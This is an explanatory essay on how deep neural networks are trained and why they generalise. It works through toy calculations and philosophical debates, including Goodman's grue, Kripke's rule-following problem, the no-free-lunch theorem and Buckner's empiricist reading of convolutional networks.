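# What deep learning systems represent, and whether philosophy can explain what they do

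## How do deep learning systems learn, and what needs explaining?

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs by training them on examples. In ordinary programming, the programmer writes out the steps that lead from input to output. In deep learning, the programmer writes a very large adjustable formula, called a deep neural network, and a procedure that keeps adjusting it until its outputs on the examples are correct. Chatbots, image generators and the programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go were all made this way.

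Nobody wrote the rules that a trained network follows, so researchers cannot look them up. The training code does not settle whether the numbers inside the network stand for anything, or whether a program that wins at Go understands the game or wants to win. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about these questions and about what it would take to explain such a system. Readers need only some knowledge of how the systems work to follow these disagreements.

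### Units, layers and weights

A network consists of many small units that do nearly the same simple arithmetic. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, puts the total through a fixed function and passes on the output. One common function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* compares the units to nerve cells and the weights to the synapses between them, with positive weights exciting the receiving unit and negative weights inhibiting it.

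The units sit in layers. The input layer holds the numbers that describe the case at hand, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Every later layer computes its numbers from the layer before, and the last one gives the answer, perhaps one number for "cat" and one for "dog". *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) calls the number of layers the network's depth and the number of units in a layer its width. Without the fixed function between the layers, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single round of multiplying and adding, so extra layers would not let the network compute anything more.

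A network's weights are its connection strengths, which are set by training and stay fixed while the finished network runs. Its activations are the numbers that the units take on while processing one input, so they change with every photograph. Programmers don't specify which features the units respond to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts for policymakers, describes how units in the first layers of an image network typically respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns as complex as faces.

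### The training loop

Training usually starts from random weights and repeats one short cycle. The network produces an output for an example. A formula, the loss, turns the gap between that output and the desired one into a single number, which is larger the worse the output. Then the training program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The name for this last step is gradient descent. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the slope of the loss for that weight: how steeply the loss would rise if that weight alone went up. The rule is

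new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope,

where the learning rate is a small number that the programmer chooses.

A single unit with two weights can illustrate this. Suppose its inputs are 1 and 2, its weights are 0.5 and 0.25, and the desired output is 2. This example omits the fixed function to keep the arithmetic short.

- Output: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.
- Loss (the squared error): (1 − 2)² = 1.
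- Slope for the first weight: 2 × (1 − 2) × 1 = −2.
- Slope for the second weight: 2 × (1 − 2) × 2 = −4.
- Update with a learning rate of 0.05: the first weight rises to 0.6 and the second to 0.45.

The same input now gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.5, and the loss has dropped from 1 to 0.25. The second weight moved twice as far as the first because its input was twice as large, so changing it affects the output more. A learning rate of 0.25 would have overshot to an output of 3.5 and raised the loss to 2.25, which is why much of the work of training goes into choosing the step size.

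In a deep network, a weight in an early layer affects the loss only through all the layers that come after it. Backpropagation computes the slope of the loss with respect to that weight by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output, one layer at a time. The cycle is otherwise the same as in the toy case, but developers of the largest models run it for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

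The toy case is also a small example of the puzzle that has most occupied theorists. Repeating the update drives the weights towards 0.7 and 0.65, where the loss is zero. But the weights 2 and 0 also give zero loss on this example, as do 0 and 1 and infinitely many other pairs. For a new input of 1 and 0, these three settings produce 0.7, 2 and 0. All three fit the training example equally well, so the starting weights and the update rule determined which one training approached. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to some of the rules that fit its data rather than others, and generalisation is good performance on cases outside the training data. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, so the range of possible solutions is vast.

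### Where the score comes from

The loop needs something to tell better outputs from worse ones, and there are several places to get it.

In supervised learning, people provide the right answers. The training set might contain photographs of faces, each labeled with the person's sex. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the label.

Next-word prediction needs no labels, because the text itself supplies the next word. In 1991 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences made from only 23 words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that these sentences could contain relative clauses inside relative clauses, so that a singular "man" near the start required "runs" much later, with plural nouns such as "dogs" and "cats" in between. Nobody can predict the exact next word of such a sentence, so the fair test was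 whether the network activated the output units for all the grammatical continuations and no others. After long training, Elman's networks did this perfectly, even on new sentences. Large language models begin with essentially the same task, using much of the internet's text.

In reinforcement learning, the system is not given the right answers. In the standard description, which *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) sets out for games, a system takes an action in some situation, ends up in a new situation and receives a number called the reward. The rule by which the system chooses its actions is its policy. A value function estimates the total future reward from a situation if the system follows that policy. In chess or Go the reward usually comes only at the end (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), so the training program has to work out which of many earlier moves deserve the credit.

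One widely used method, temporal-difference learning, does this by nudging the estimate for each position towards the estimate for the position that followed:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)].

Here s is the old position and s′ the new one, r is the reward received between them, α is the learning rate and γ sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Suppose the value function assigns 0.2 to the old position and 0.6 to the new one, r is 0, α is 0.1 and γ is 1. The old position's value then rises to 0.24. Over thousands of games, wins and losses affect the values of the final positions first, then those of earlier positions, back to the opening.

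In self-play the program plays both sides, so every improvement in its policy also gives it a stronger opponent. Backgammon shows how much the source of the score can matter. According to Plaat, Gerald Tesauro trained a program named Neurogammon in 1990 by supervised learning on 400 games that he had played himself. The program therefore had little chance to discover anything he had never tried. Its successor, TD-Gammon, had the same hand-designed inputs but learned by reinforcement, and it reached the level of world-class tournament players.

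Developers train today's language models in stages, first on next-word prediction, then on selected examples, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Usually, the procedure that changes the network's weights uses the reward, but the network never receives it as an input. A trained network therefore need not contain anything that represents the reward.

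### Looking inside

Researchers often describe a layer as detecting edges, or a group of units as encoding the language of a text. These descriptions treat an internal state as a representation, meaning a state whose job in the system is to carry information about something, and which can therefore be wrong. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for the mechanisms inside trained networks, has tended to use "feature" for both, so a "curve feature" may be a unit in the network or a curve in the picture.

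NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to read English text aloud, shows why it matters to distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. Analysis of its hidden units (those between input and output) showed that vowels and consonants each had a characteristic pattern of activity spread across all the hidden units, rather than a unit of their own. If these patterns are representations, the vehicle is a whole pattern and the content is something like "vowel". Philosophers have several rival theories of what gives a pattern that content, or any content.

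Researchers mostly use two tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to read a given property off a network's activations. For example, researchers might run a thousand photographs through an image network, half of them taken outdoors, record the activations in a middle layer, and train the probe to identify the outdoor photographs from those activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new photographs, the activations contain that information, but later layers may still ignore it. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene by deliberately changing the activations. If shifting them along the "outdoors" direction changes the output from "cat" to "dog", the network's answer depends on that state.

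A dispute over language models shows why both tools are necessary. In 2023, as Williams and colleagues recount, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that could classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations, and described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that existing probes generalised badly. They also objected that a state that carries information is not a belief unless the system uses it to guide what it does. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then changed the experiment in response to this philosophical objection, building new sets of statements and adding interventions.

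### From connectionism to deep learning

Philosophers were already debating neural networks in the 1980s, when connectionists sought to explain the mind with such networks instead of symbols and rules. An early example was a network by David Rumelhart and James McClelland (1986) that learned the past tenses of 460 English verbs in about 200 rounds of training. For part of the training it made errors like "broked", much as children do. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that it handled some new regular verbs poorly, and took this as a sign that networks match patterns without mastering rules.

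Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a deeper objection the same year. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They argued that a mind that builds sentences from symbols would have both abilities, whereas a network can be trained to have only one. David Chalmers replied that the brain is itself a neural network, so by the same reasoning human thought could not have this regularity either. Other critics pointed out that a symbolic program can also be written to handle only one of the sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that neither architecture explains the regularity without further assumptions, which seems right.

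Most philosophers paid little attention when the networks then changed. Buckner's *Deep Learning* (2019) remarked that the profession had been "largely silent on this technology so far", and its preprint found "virtually no discussion" of it in mainstream philosophy journals as of 2018. Philosophers who did mention it tended to repeat the old arguments, although the networks of the 1980s had at most three or four layers between input and output and the image networks of the 2010s had from five to 250 or more. More philosophers now study deep learning. Buckner's later *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* argues that its successes support a moderate form of empiricism, and philosophers such as Levinstein and Herrmann run experiments on the models themselves.

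### Four questions in one

Buckner also noted that there was no generally accepted explanation of why these networks work so well. Someone who wants such an explanation may be asking any of at least four questions: why training produces systems that generalise; how a particular trained network gets from its input to its output; what the network's internal states are about, if anything; or what the system aims at, if anything.

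Suppose an image classifier is trained to sort photographs of cats and dogs, in which most of the dogs stood on grass and most of the cats sat indoors, and it does well on new photographs from the same source. A good theory of training might explain why networks of this kind, with this sort of data, usually do well. No complete theory of that sort exists yet. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the classical mathematics of learning does not explain why training selects some of the solutions that fit the data perfectly over others. But even if a complete theory existed, one network might rely on the shape of the muzzle and another on the grass, and both would score well on these photographs. Explaining why both succeed would not establish which feature a particular network uses.

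Lillicrap and Kording (2019) discuss this gap in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They observe that the code for a network that learns to recognise objects fits in fewer than 100 lines, and that students understand it. After training, researchers can inspect every weight and activation, but nobody could explain how the network told a cat from a dog. Interpretability researchers have since found many recognisable mechanisms in large models, though Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, still call that field largely qualitative. They are also less satisfied than Lillicrap and Kording with what is known about training, which they think still rests mostly on trial and error. The two papers are compatible if we distinguish knowing what each line of the training code does from knowing why running it produces a good classifier.

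Suppose interpretability researchers trace the cat-and-dog network's answer to a pattern of activity in a middle layer. When the pattern is strong, the score for "dog" goes up, and when they suppress it, the score falls. They now know a good deal about how the network computes its output, but not whether the pattern represents grass, the colour green or being outdoors, because these nearly always came together in the training photographs. Photographs of green carpets would help to separate the candidates, but how researchers interpret the results depends on what they think makes a state represent one thing rather than another. Simon and colleagues likewise expect the mathematical theory of training they hope for to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself.

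If the pattern does represent grass, we can expect the system to have trouble with a dog on a beach, so answering one of the questions can help answer another. But it would not tell us why training led the system to rely on grass when muzzles were also available.

An account of the classifier's training, workings and representations also leaves open whether it is trying to do anything. Its designers wanted it to recognise dogs, and the loss measured how well its outputs agreed with the labels, but the trained network only turns a photograph into two numbers. One can reasonably hold that it has no aim without changing anything in that account. This is harder to hold about a program that chooses a hundred moves in a row, adjusts to whatever its opponent does, and nearly always wins.

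## Why do trained networks succeed on new cases?

The question of why trained networks generalise is a new version of an old philosophical problem. In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that no number of past observations logically guarantees anything about the next one. The same problem applies to a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs. Endlessly many rules fit its training photographs, and some of them give the wrong answer on every photograph outside the training set. Yet training selects one rule, and that rule usually works well on new photographs.

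### Rules that agree on everything so far

The philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened Hume's problem with an invented word. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. If we generalise from "green", we expect an emerald first examined in 2051 to be green, but if we generalise from "grue", we expect it to be blue. The evidence and the form of the inference are the same in both cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning by induction therefore requires a distinction between predicates that we may project onto new cases and predicates that we may not.

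An obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition includes a date. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) considers this objection alongside others, such as that grue is an unnatural property. Goodman replied to the objection about dates by adding a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise. So which predicate looks simple depends on the vocabulary we start with.

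Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it in many more past predictions. Critics doubt that entrenchment is enough to solve the problem. In any case, a network with random starting weights has no past predictions to draw on. If something favours green-like rules over grue-like ones, it must come from the network's design, its starting weights or the training procedure, which together make up its inductive bias.

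A related argument concerns what it is to follow a rule. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that any course of action can be made to agree with some rule, and Saul Kripke illustrated this with an arithmetical example in 1982. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 calculates 68 + 57 as 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, the right answer is 5, and no past calculation rules this out.

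Suppose a network learns addition from examples with numbers below 57, and then outputs 125 for 68 + 57. Its weights determine this output, but they don't settle whether it is adding. The encyclopedia article *Rule Following* gives two reasons why Kripke's sceptic denies that people's dispositions settle which rule they are following: dispositions are finite, whereas a rule covers infinitely many cases, and dispositions sometimes depart from the rule. If the network outputs 11,402 for 8,417 + 2,995, which is ten too low, we could call this a mistake in addition or the correct value of some other function. We can't choose between these descriptions by inspecting the weights, because the network would produce the same number either way.

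Whether a network succeeds on new cases depends on a standard that people bring to it, such as the labels they would give. Someone who only wants to predict the network's outputs can run it without this standard, but they need the standard to judge whether those outputs are successful. A system can also fail by this standard while acting competently, if it pursues an aim that matched the intended one only during training.

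### No free lunch

In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert gave the problem a mathematical form, the no-free-lunch theorem. A small case shows how it works. Suppose three yes/no features describe every animal: whether it has whiskers, whether it barks and whether it climbs. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible descriptions. A learning program sees the correct label, "cat" or "dog", for five of them and has to predict the other three. Those three can have labels in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, all of them consistent with the training data. Whatever the program predicts, its score depends on which of the eight is true:

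| Correct predictions out of three | Number of completions |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 |

Across the eight completions, the program makes 24 predictions and gets 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12 right, or 50%. A program that always predicted the opposite would also average 50%, as would guessing by coin flip.

This average gives all eight completions equal weight. If all eight were equally likely, labels on five animals would tell us nothing about the other three, so learning would fail. The theorem shows that a learner can beat chance only if its bias suits the problems it meets. For a long time people took this as a reason to build a specialised learner for each field. But as Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, practitioners now use one network design, the transformer, for text, images and much else.

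The theorem allows for this if text and images have something in common, and Simon and colleagues infer that they do. For example, word frequencies in many languages follow a power law, and images and sounds also share power-law patterns and structure at several scales.

### The random-label experiment

Before deep learning, the standard explanation of generalisation was that a good learner chooses from a limited set of rules. The philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn illustrate this in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) with a shopper who predicts from colour and softness whether a mango is good. Each mango is a point on a square, and a rule divides the square into good and bad regions. An accidental pattern in the shopper's past purchases will rarely fit a rule if the rules must be straight lines, but it will always fit one if they can be any wiggly curve.

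The usual measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a square have dimension three, because they can split three suitably placed mangoes in all eight ways but cannot split any four in all sixteen. The dimension can exceed the number of adjustable numbers in a rule. Sine curves whose only adjustable number is the frequency have infinite dimension, because a fast enough wave can fit any labels on any number of suitably chosen points.

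In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved that if this dimension is finite, then with enough data the error on the training set is very probably close to the error on new cases, for every rule in the class at once. If it is infinite, there is no such guarantee. The theorem assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training cases, which is a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but it does not assume that simple rules are more likely to be true. A class of rules can also be too small to contain a good one, so textbooks advised a compromise between flexibility and restraint.

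Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether deep networks generalise because they can express only a limited set of rules. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks, and replaced every training label with one chosen at random. Then they trained standard networks on this data with the same settings used for the original labels. The random labels had no relation to the images, so networks limited in this way should have failed even on the training set.

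A small version of Inception, an image network with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs whether the labels were true or random. On new photographs, it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random labels, about what guessing would achieve. Training on random labels took only modestly longer. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a bigger version of Inception fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

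The two conditions used the same architecture, number of weights and training procedure, and differed only in the labels. The class of rules was therefore the same size in both, so its size cannot explain why one network generalised and the other did not. The usual methods of regularisation did not make the difference either. Training on randomly cropped photographs and penalising large weights raised Inception's accuracy on new photographs only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

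In a less discussed comparison from the same experiment, a plain network with slightly more weights than Inception also fitted the training set perfectly when given the true labels, but scored only 52.39% on new photographs. Inception applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image, which suits photographs because a frog can appear anywhere in the frame. Both networks could memorise the training set but generalised very differently, so a network's design affects generalisation in some way other than by limiting what the network can fit.

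None of this refutes the 1971 theorem, because large networks do not meet its conditions. Sterkenburg and colleagues also argue that no better theorem of the same kind will help. If 10% of labels are unpredictable noise, any rule will be wrong on at least 10% of new cases. A network that fits every training label has a training error of zero, so its error on new cases will be at least ten percentage points higher, however much data there is.

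### How training chooses among perfect fits

If many rules fit the data perfectly, we have to explain which of them training selects. The toy unit with inputs 1 and 2 and a desired output of 2 illustrates one mechanism. Each step of gradient descent changes its second weight exactly twice as much as its first, so if both weights start at zero, the only perfect fit they can reach is 0.4 and 0.8. The squares of these weights add up to 0.8, the smallest total of any perfect fit. The total is 1 for the solution 0 and 1, and 4 for the solution 2 and 0. The preference for small weights is a by-product of the update rule and was not specified by anyone.

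Models that are linear in this sense always behave this way when training starts from zero. Small weights often correspond to smooth functions, which do not swing wildly between training examples. Many theorists suspect that something similar happens in deep networks. Peter Bartlett and colleagues, whose work Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, showed in simple cases how a perfect fit to noisy data can be harmless. In these cases, the learned function is the sum of a smooth part, which makes the predictions, and a set of narrow spikes, which fit the mislabelled examples and have almost no effect elsewhere.

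This also helps to explain double descent, which Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made famous in 2019. They trained models of increasing size and measured the error on new cases. At first the error fell and then rose, the usual textbook pattern. It peaked around the size at which the model could just fit every training example, then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. At the peak, the model has very few ways to fit all the examples, and noise in the labels distorts what it learns. A larger model has many more ways to fit them. If it can represent every fit that a smaller model can, its smoothest fit is at least as smooth as the smaller model's, so extra weights help if training favours smooth fits.

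*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimated that researchers understood about 95% of double descent. It attributed the remaining difficulty to a different problem, determining when fitting noise does harm in models beyond the simplest ones.

The source of the preference for simple fits is less settled. The toy case suggests that it comes from gradient descent, but Wilson thinks gradient descent contributes little to it in deep networks. Wilson cites an experiment by Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues (2022), who chose weights at random until they found a set with low loss. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained normally. Wilson's explanation is that, among the settings of a large network that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that generalise badly, so almost any search will find a good one. If so, the preference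 comes mostly from the architecture, which would also be consistent with the gap between Inception and the plain network.

### Does older theory already cover this?

Wilson goes further and denies that these effects ever required a new theory. Physicists had described double descent by 1989, and Belkin's own paper found it in models that are not neural networks. A polynomial with terms up to the 150th power can also show the pattern, given a penalty on each term that grows steeply with its power. It fits a straight line to data that lie on one, because higher powers would add to the penalty, but it can still bend through every point of pure noise. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that does not exclude the others.

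The theory that Wilson has in mind attaches a guarantee to the particular rule that training finds, according to how briefly one can describe it. For error rates, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of training examples and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the rule, in a programming language fixed in advance. Nobody can compute K exactly, but the size of a compressed file that stores the network gives an upper limit, apart from a small correction.

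Suppose there are 50,000 training photographs, δ is 0.05, and the trained network compresses to 1,000 bits. The square root is then about 0.08, so the error on new photographs is very probably no more than 8 percentage points above the training error. If the labels are random, recording 50,000 choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and a network that has memorised them cannot compress to fewer. The square root is then about 1.07, and a limit of 107% on the error rules nothing out. So this formula separates the two cases in the random-label experiment, which the size of the class could not do. The limits for real networks can be useful too. Wilson reports a limit of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights.

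This is a strong reply to the claim that memorising noise and generalising well are mathematically incompatible. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that it still leaves a gap in the explanation. The guarantee is informative only if some short program fits the data, and the theorem does not establish that one will. The theorem also holds for any programming language chosen before the data are seen. That includes a language with short names for grue-like rules and long names for ordinary ones, which would give useless limits for networks trained on photographs. Goodman's point about vocabulary applies here. When theorists say that networks prefer simple rules, they mean simple in some particular language, and the choice of language is part of the bias that needs explaining.

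Both sides can accept the formula. If a network has found a short rule that fits its training data, the formula explains why the rule also works on new cases from the same source. But mathematics alone cannot explain why photographs of animals have short rules at all.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues think that a scientific theory of training is emerging, which they call "learning mechanics" by analogy with the mechanics of moving bodies. It would describe how weights change during training and predict measurable averages, such as the loss, without tracking each weight. They support this with five kinds of work: exact solutions of simplified networks, studies of infinitely large networks, empirical laws, theories of training settings such as the learning rate, and patterns that recur across very different systems.

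Some of the predictions are precise, including one about the sharpness of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes in the direction where it changes fastest. If the loss along one weight w is ½aw², the sharpness is a, and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηa)w. When a is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. The toy unit has a sharpness of 10, so its error grows at any learning rate above 0.2, as it did at 0.25. When typical networks train on all their data at every step, the sharpness climbs to about 2/η and then hovers there, but training does not break down. Theorists cannot yet fully explain why the sharpness climbs, but they have worked out that it stops because the weights begin to oscillate, which pushes them towards flatter regions.

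Other results already guide engineering. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as a power of the amount of data, computation or network size. If the power were −0.1, ten times as much data would multiply the loss by about 0.79. Developers can use such a curve to forecast the result of a large training run from small ones. Work on infinitely wide networks has shown how to adjust training settings as networks get wider, so that a learning rate tuned on a small network is still nearly the best for a much larger one.

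In the solvable networks, which lack the fixed function between layers, training picks up the strongest relationships between inputs and outputs first and the weaker ones later. More realistic networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones. Different designs appear to share much of their bias, since image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

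Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, credits scaling laws and the theory of very wide networks with predictive power, but thinks the field falls well short of a mature science. The law of gravity that holds on the Earth's surface also governs the Moon, whereas most regularities in deep learning hold only in settings close to those where researchers found them. No general theory predicts when an input will be too unlike the training data for a network to handle. Because several plausible explanations often fit the same behaviour, many explanations are post hoc, meaning researchers proposed them after seeing a result and did not test them on a new one.

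The two papers disagree less about prediction than their tones suggest. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably calculate the exponent in a scaling law from the data and the architecture. They also say it is an open problem whether deep networks minimise any definite kind of complexity. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a scaling law may summarise what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism. Learning mechanics has passed real tests, but mostly on quantities such as loss, sharpness and the best learning rate. Nguyen's complaint has more force on the question of why networks generalise. The main accounts of random labels and double descent in large networks became prominent after the experiments, even though, as Wilson insists, much of the mathematics was older.

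### Why would the world reward this preference?

Suppose learning mechanics succeeds completely, so that researchers can calculate which of the perfect fits training will select for any network and any data set. They would know, for example, that training selects smooth functions or functions with short descriptions. They could then predict the classifier's answer to any new photograph, but they could not explain from the theory of training alone why so many of those answers are correct. In the example with three yes/no features, every selection rule does well on some completions and fails on others, and researchers cannot learn which completion is true by studying the rule.

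Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to fill this gap. One is to say that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen has proposed, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. But this claim is very general and explains little about particular kinds of data, such as photographs of frogs. The success of deep learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but it would then be circular to explain that success by the world's simplicity.

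The data may instead be simple, partly because people made them so. People chose categories such as frogs and trucks, centred the animals in the frame and threw out blurred pictures. This is plausible for a curated collection like CIFAR-10, but less so for internet text, which developers gather in bulk with much less curation.

The third approach looks for structure in particular kinds of data instead of a general principle. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs of the real world have very specific statistics, including power laws and correlations among many pixels at once, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. This approach seems the most promising of the three because it makes specific claims that could prove false. It implies that a bias that works for images may do badly on other data. Damien Teney and colleagues reported an example in 2025, finding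 that the simplicity bias of common networks is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tables of data.

Even within one kind of data, a preference for simple rules may not favour the rule people had in mind. Nguyen cites a well-known finding that image classifiers recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. The rule "cows stand on grass" is simple and fitted the data well, but it does not hold for cows in general.

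An account like Batterman and Woodward's could explain why the network succeeds on grass and fails on the beach by describing what the photographs taken so far have in common. It would not show that next year's photographs will have the same statistics. Hume's argument applies to the inference from past photographs to future ones, just as it does when people expect the next emerald to be green.

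## Does their success support an empiricist view of the mind?

How well a network does on new cases depends partly on the biases of its design and partly on its training data. Philosophers have long argued about a similar division in people. Empiricists such as John Locke and David Hume held that all our ideas come from experience, while rationalists such as René Descartes held that some are innate. The rationalists' modern successors, called nativists, think people are born with concepts or learning systems for particular subjects, such as grammar or number. *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, the opening chapter of Buckner's *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, argues that deep learning makes empiricism considerably more plausible. On this view, trained networks can do something that early empiricists attributed to the mind but could not explain.

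### The general idea of a triangle

Every triangle anyone has seen had a particular size and angles. Yet people can think about triangles in general, for instance when they learn that the angles of any triangle add up to 180 degrees. Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene (with three unequal sides), but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this in 1710. Nobody can picture a triangle with inconsistent properties, and Berkeley doubted that children must combine countless inconsistencies before they can talk to each other.

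Berkeley and Hume tried to do without general ideas. When we prove something about triangles, they said, we think of a particular triangle and let it stand for the rest, using only the features that all triangles share. Buckner (2018), in *Empiricism without Magic*, objects that we still need to know which features are shared, and we need examples varied enough to expose a false generalisation. Someone who only ever imagined equilateral triangles might conclude that every triangle has three equal angles. Hume saw that the mind calls up suitable examples, but attributed this to a kind of magical faculty that nobody could explain.

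Empiricists therefore had to explain how a mind gets from particular examples to a general category, and from the category back to suitable examples. Buckner finds an answer to both questions in convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s.

### Filters, thresholds and pools

The design goes back to experiments on cats by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who in 1962 described two kinds of cell in the visual cortex. Simple cells fired in response to an edge at one position and angle, while complex cells responded to the same edge over a range of positions. Kunihiko Fukushima's 1979 network, Neocognitron, imitated this by alternating two kinds of unit.

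Modern convolutional networks repeat three operations. First, the network slides a filter, a small grid of weights, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. Then a threshold turns negative totals into zero. Finally, pooling divides the grid of totals into small blocks and keeps only the largest number in each.

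For example, a picture might be two pixels high and five wide, with a bright vertical stripe (1) on a dark background (0). The filter has the weights −1 and 1, so it subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. The result is 1 where dark turns to bright and −1 where bright turns to dark. Pooling then keeps the largest number in each two-by-two block. The table shows only one row of the picture because both rows are the same.

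| Step | Stripe in column 2 | Stripe in column 3 | Stripe in column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 |
| After the filter | 1 −1 0 0 | 0 1 −1 0 | 0 0 1 −1 |
| After the threshold | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| After pooling | 1 0 | 1 0 | 0 1 |

The left edge of the stripe is in different places in the first two pictures, but the pooled output is the same. In the third picture the edge has moved into the next block, so the output changes. If a later layer pooled the two blocks, it would produce 1 for all three pictures. Later layers can therefore tolerate larger shifts in position.

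A real network learns its filters' weights during training. Later filters work on the pooled output of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners, and then to whole shapes. Using the same filter at every position also reduces computation. Buckner cites a textbook calculation in which this makes edge detection about 60,000 times more efficient than in an older kind of network.

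Depth can also reduce the number of units a network needs. Two threshold units can fold the line from 0 to 1 in half, so that the output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Each further layer of two units folds the line again and doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph. Ten such layers give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 units gives at most 21. Buckner takes the folding comparison from Guido Montúfar and colleagues (2014), who used it to explain how deep networks can form intricate boundaries between categories with few units.

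### Transformational abstraction

Buckner calls the whole process transformational abstraction. Engineers call position, size and viewing angle nuisance variables because they change the picture without changing what it shows. Pixel by pixel, a chair seen from the front may look more like a table than like the same chair seen from behind. If each picture is a point in a space where similar pictures lie close together, the chairs and tables start out tangled, like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. Each layer rearranges the space a little, until the chairs lie together and a flat boundary separates them from the tables. For a given task, one format is more abstract than another if it tolerates more irrelevant variation.

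On this account, Locke's general triangle is a region of the rearranged space rather than a mental picture. The region includes equilateral and scalene triangles but is neither, so "all and none" has a coherent meaning.

Networks can also go from category to example. By 2015 researchers had built one that drew new chairs from chosen angles. Networks can't exactly reverse the steps from example to category, because pooling discards information. In the table, for instance, the output is "1 0" whether the stripe was in column 2 or column 3. Generative networks fill in the missing information with details they have learned are likely.

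Buckner's account of the mechanism needs some correction. He describes pooling across filters for different angles, which would make a network tolerate rotation, but most convolutional networks pool only across neighbouring positions of the same filter and have to learn about rotation from examples. In 2020 a team at Google showed that a transformer, which has no such pooling and few built-in assumptions about position, could match the best convolutional networks after training on hundreds of millions of pictures. This result helps the empiricist, since even less built-in structure was enough, but it also means that filters and pooling cannot be the general explanation of why networks succeed at abstraction.

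### General faculties instead of innate ideas

Serious empiricists accept that the mind starts out with some structure, because a mind without any would learn nothing. The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked that even the behaviourists relied heavily on innate mechanisms. Buckner therefore follows two nativists, Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis, who say that empiricists and nativists disagree about how specialised the innate equipment is. It can be domain-specific, like a mechanism that makes a frog dart out its tongue only at flies, or domain-general, like a memory that can store any experience.

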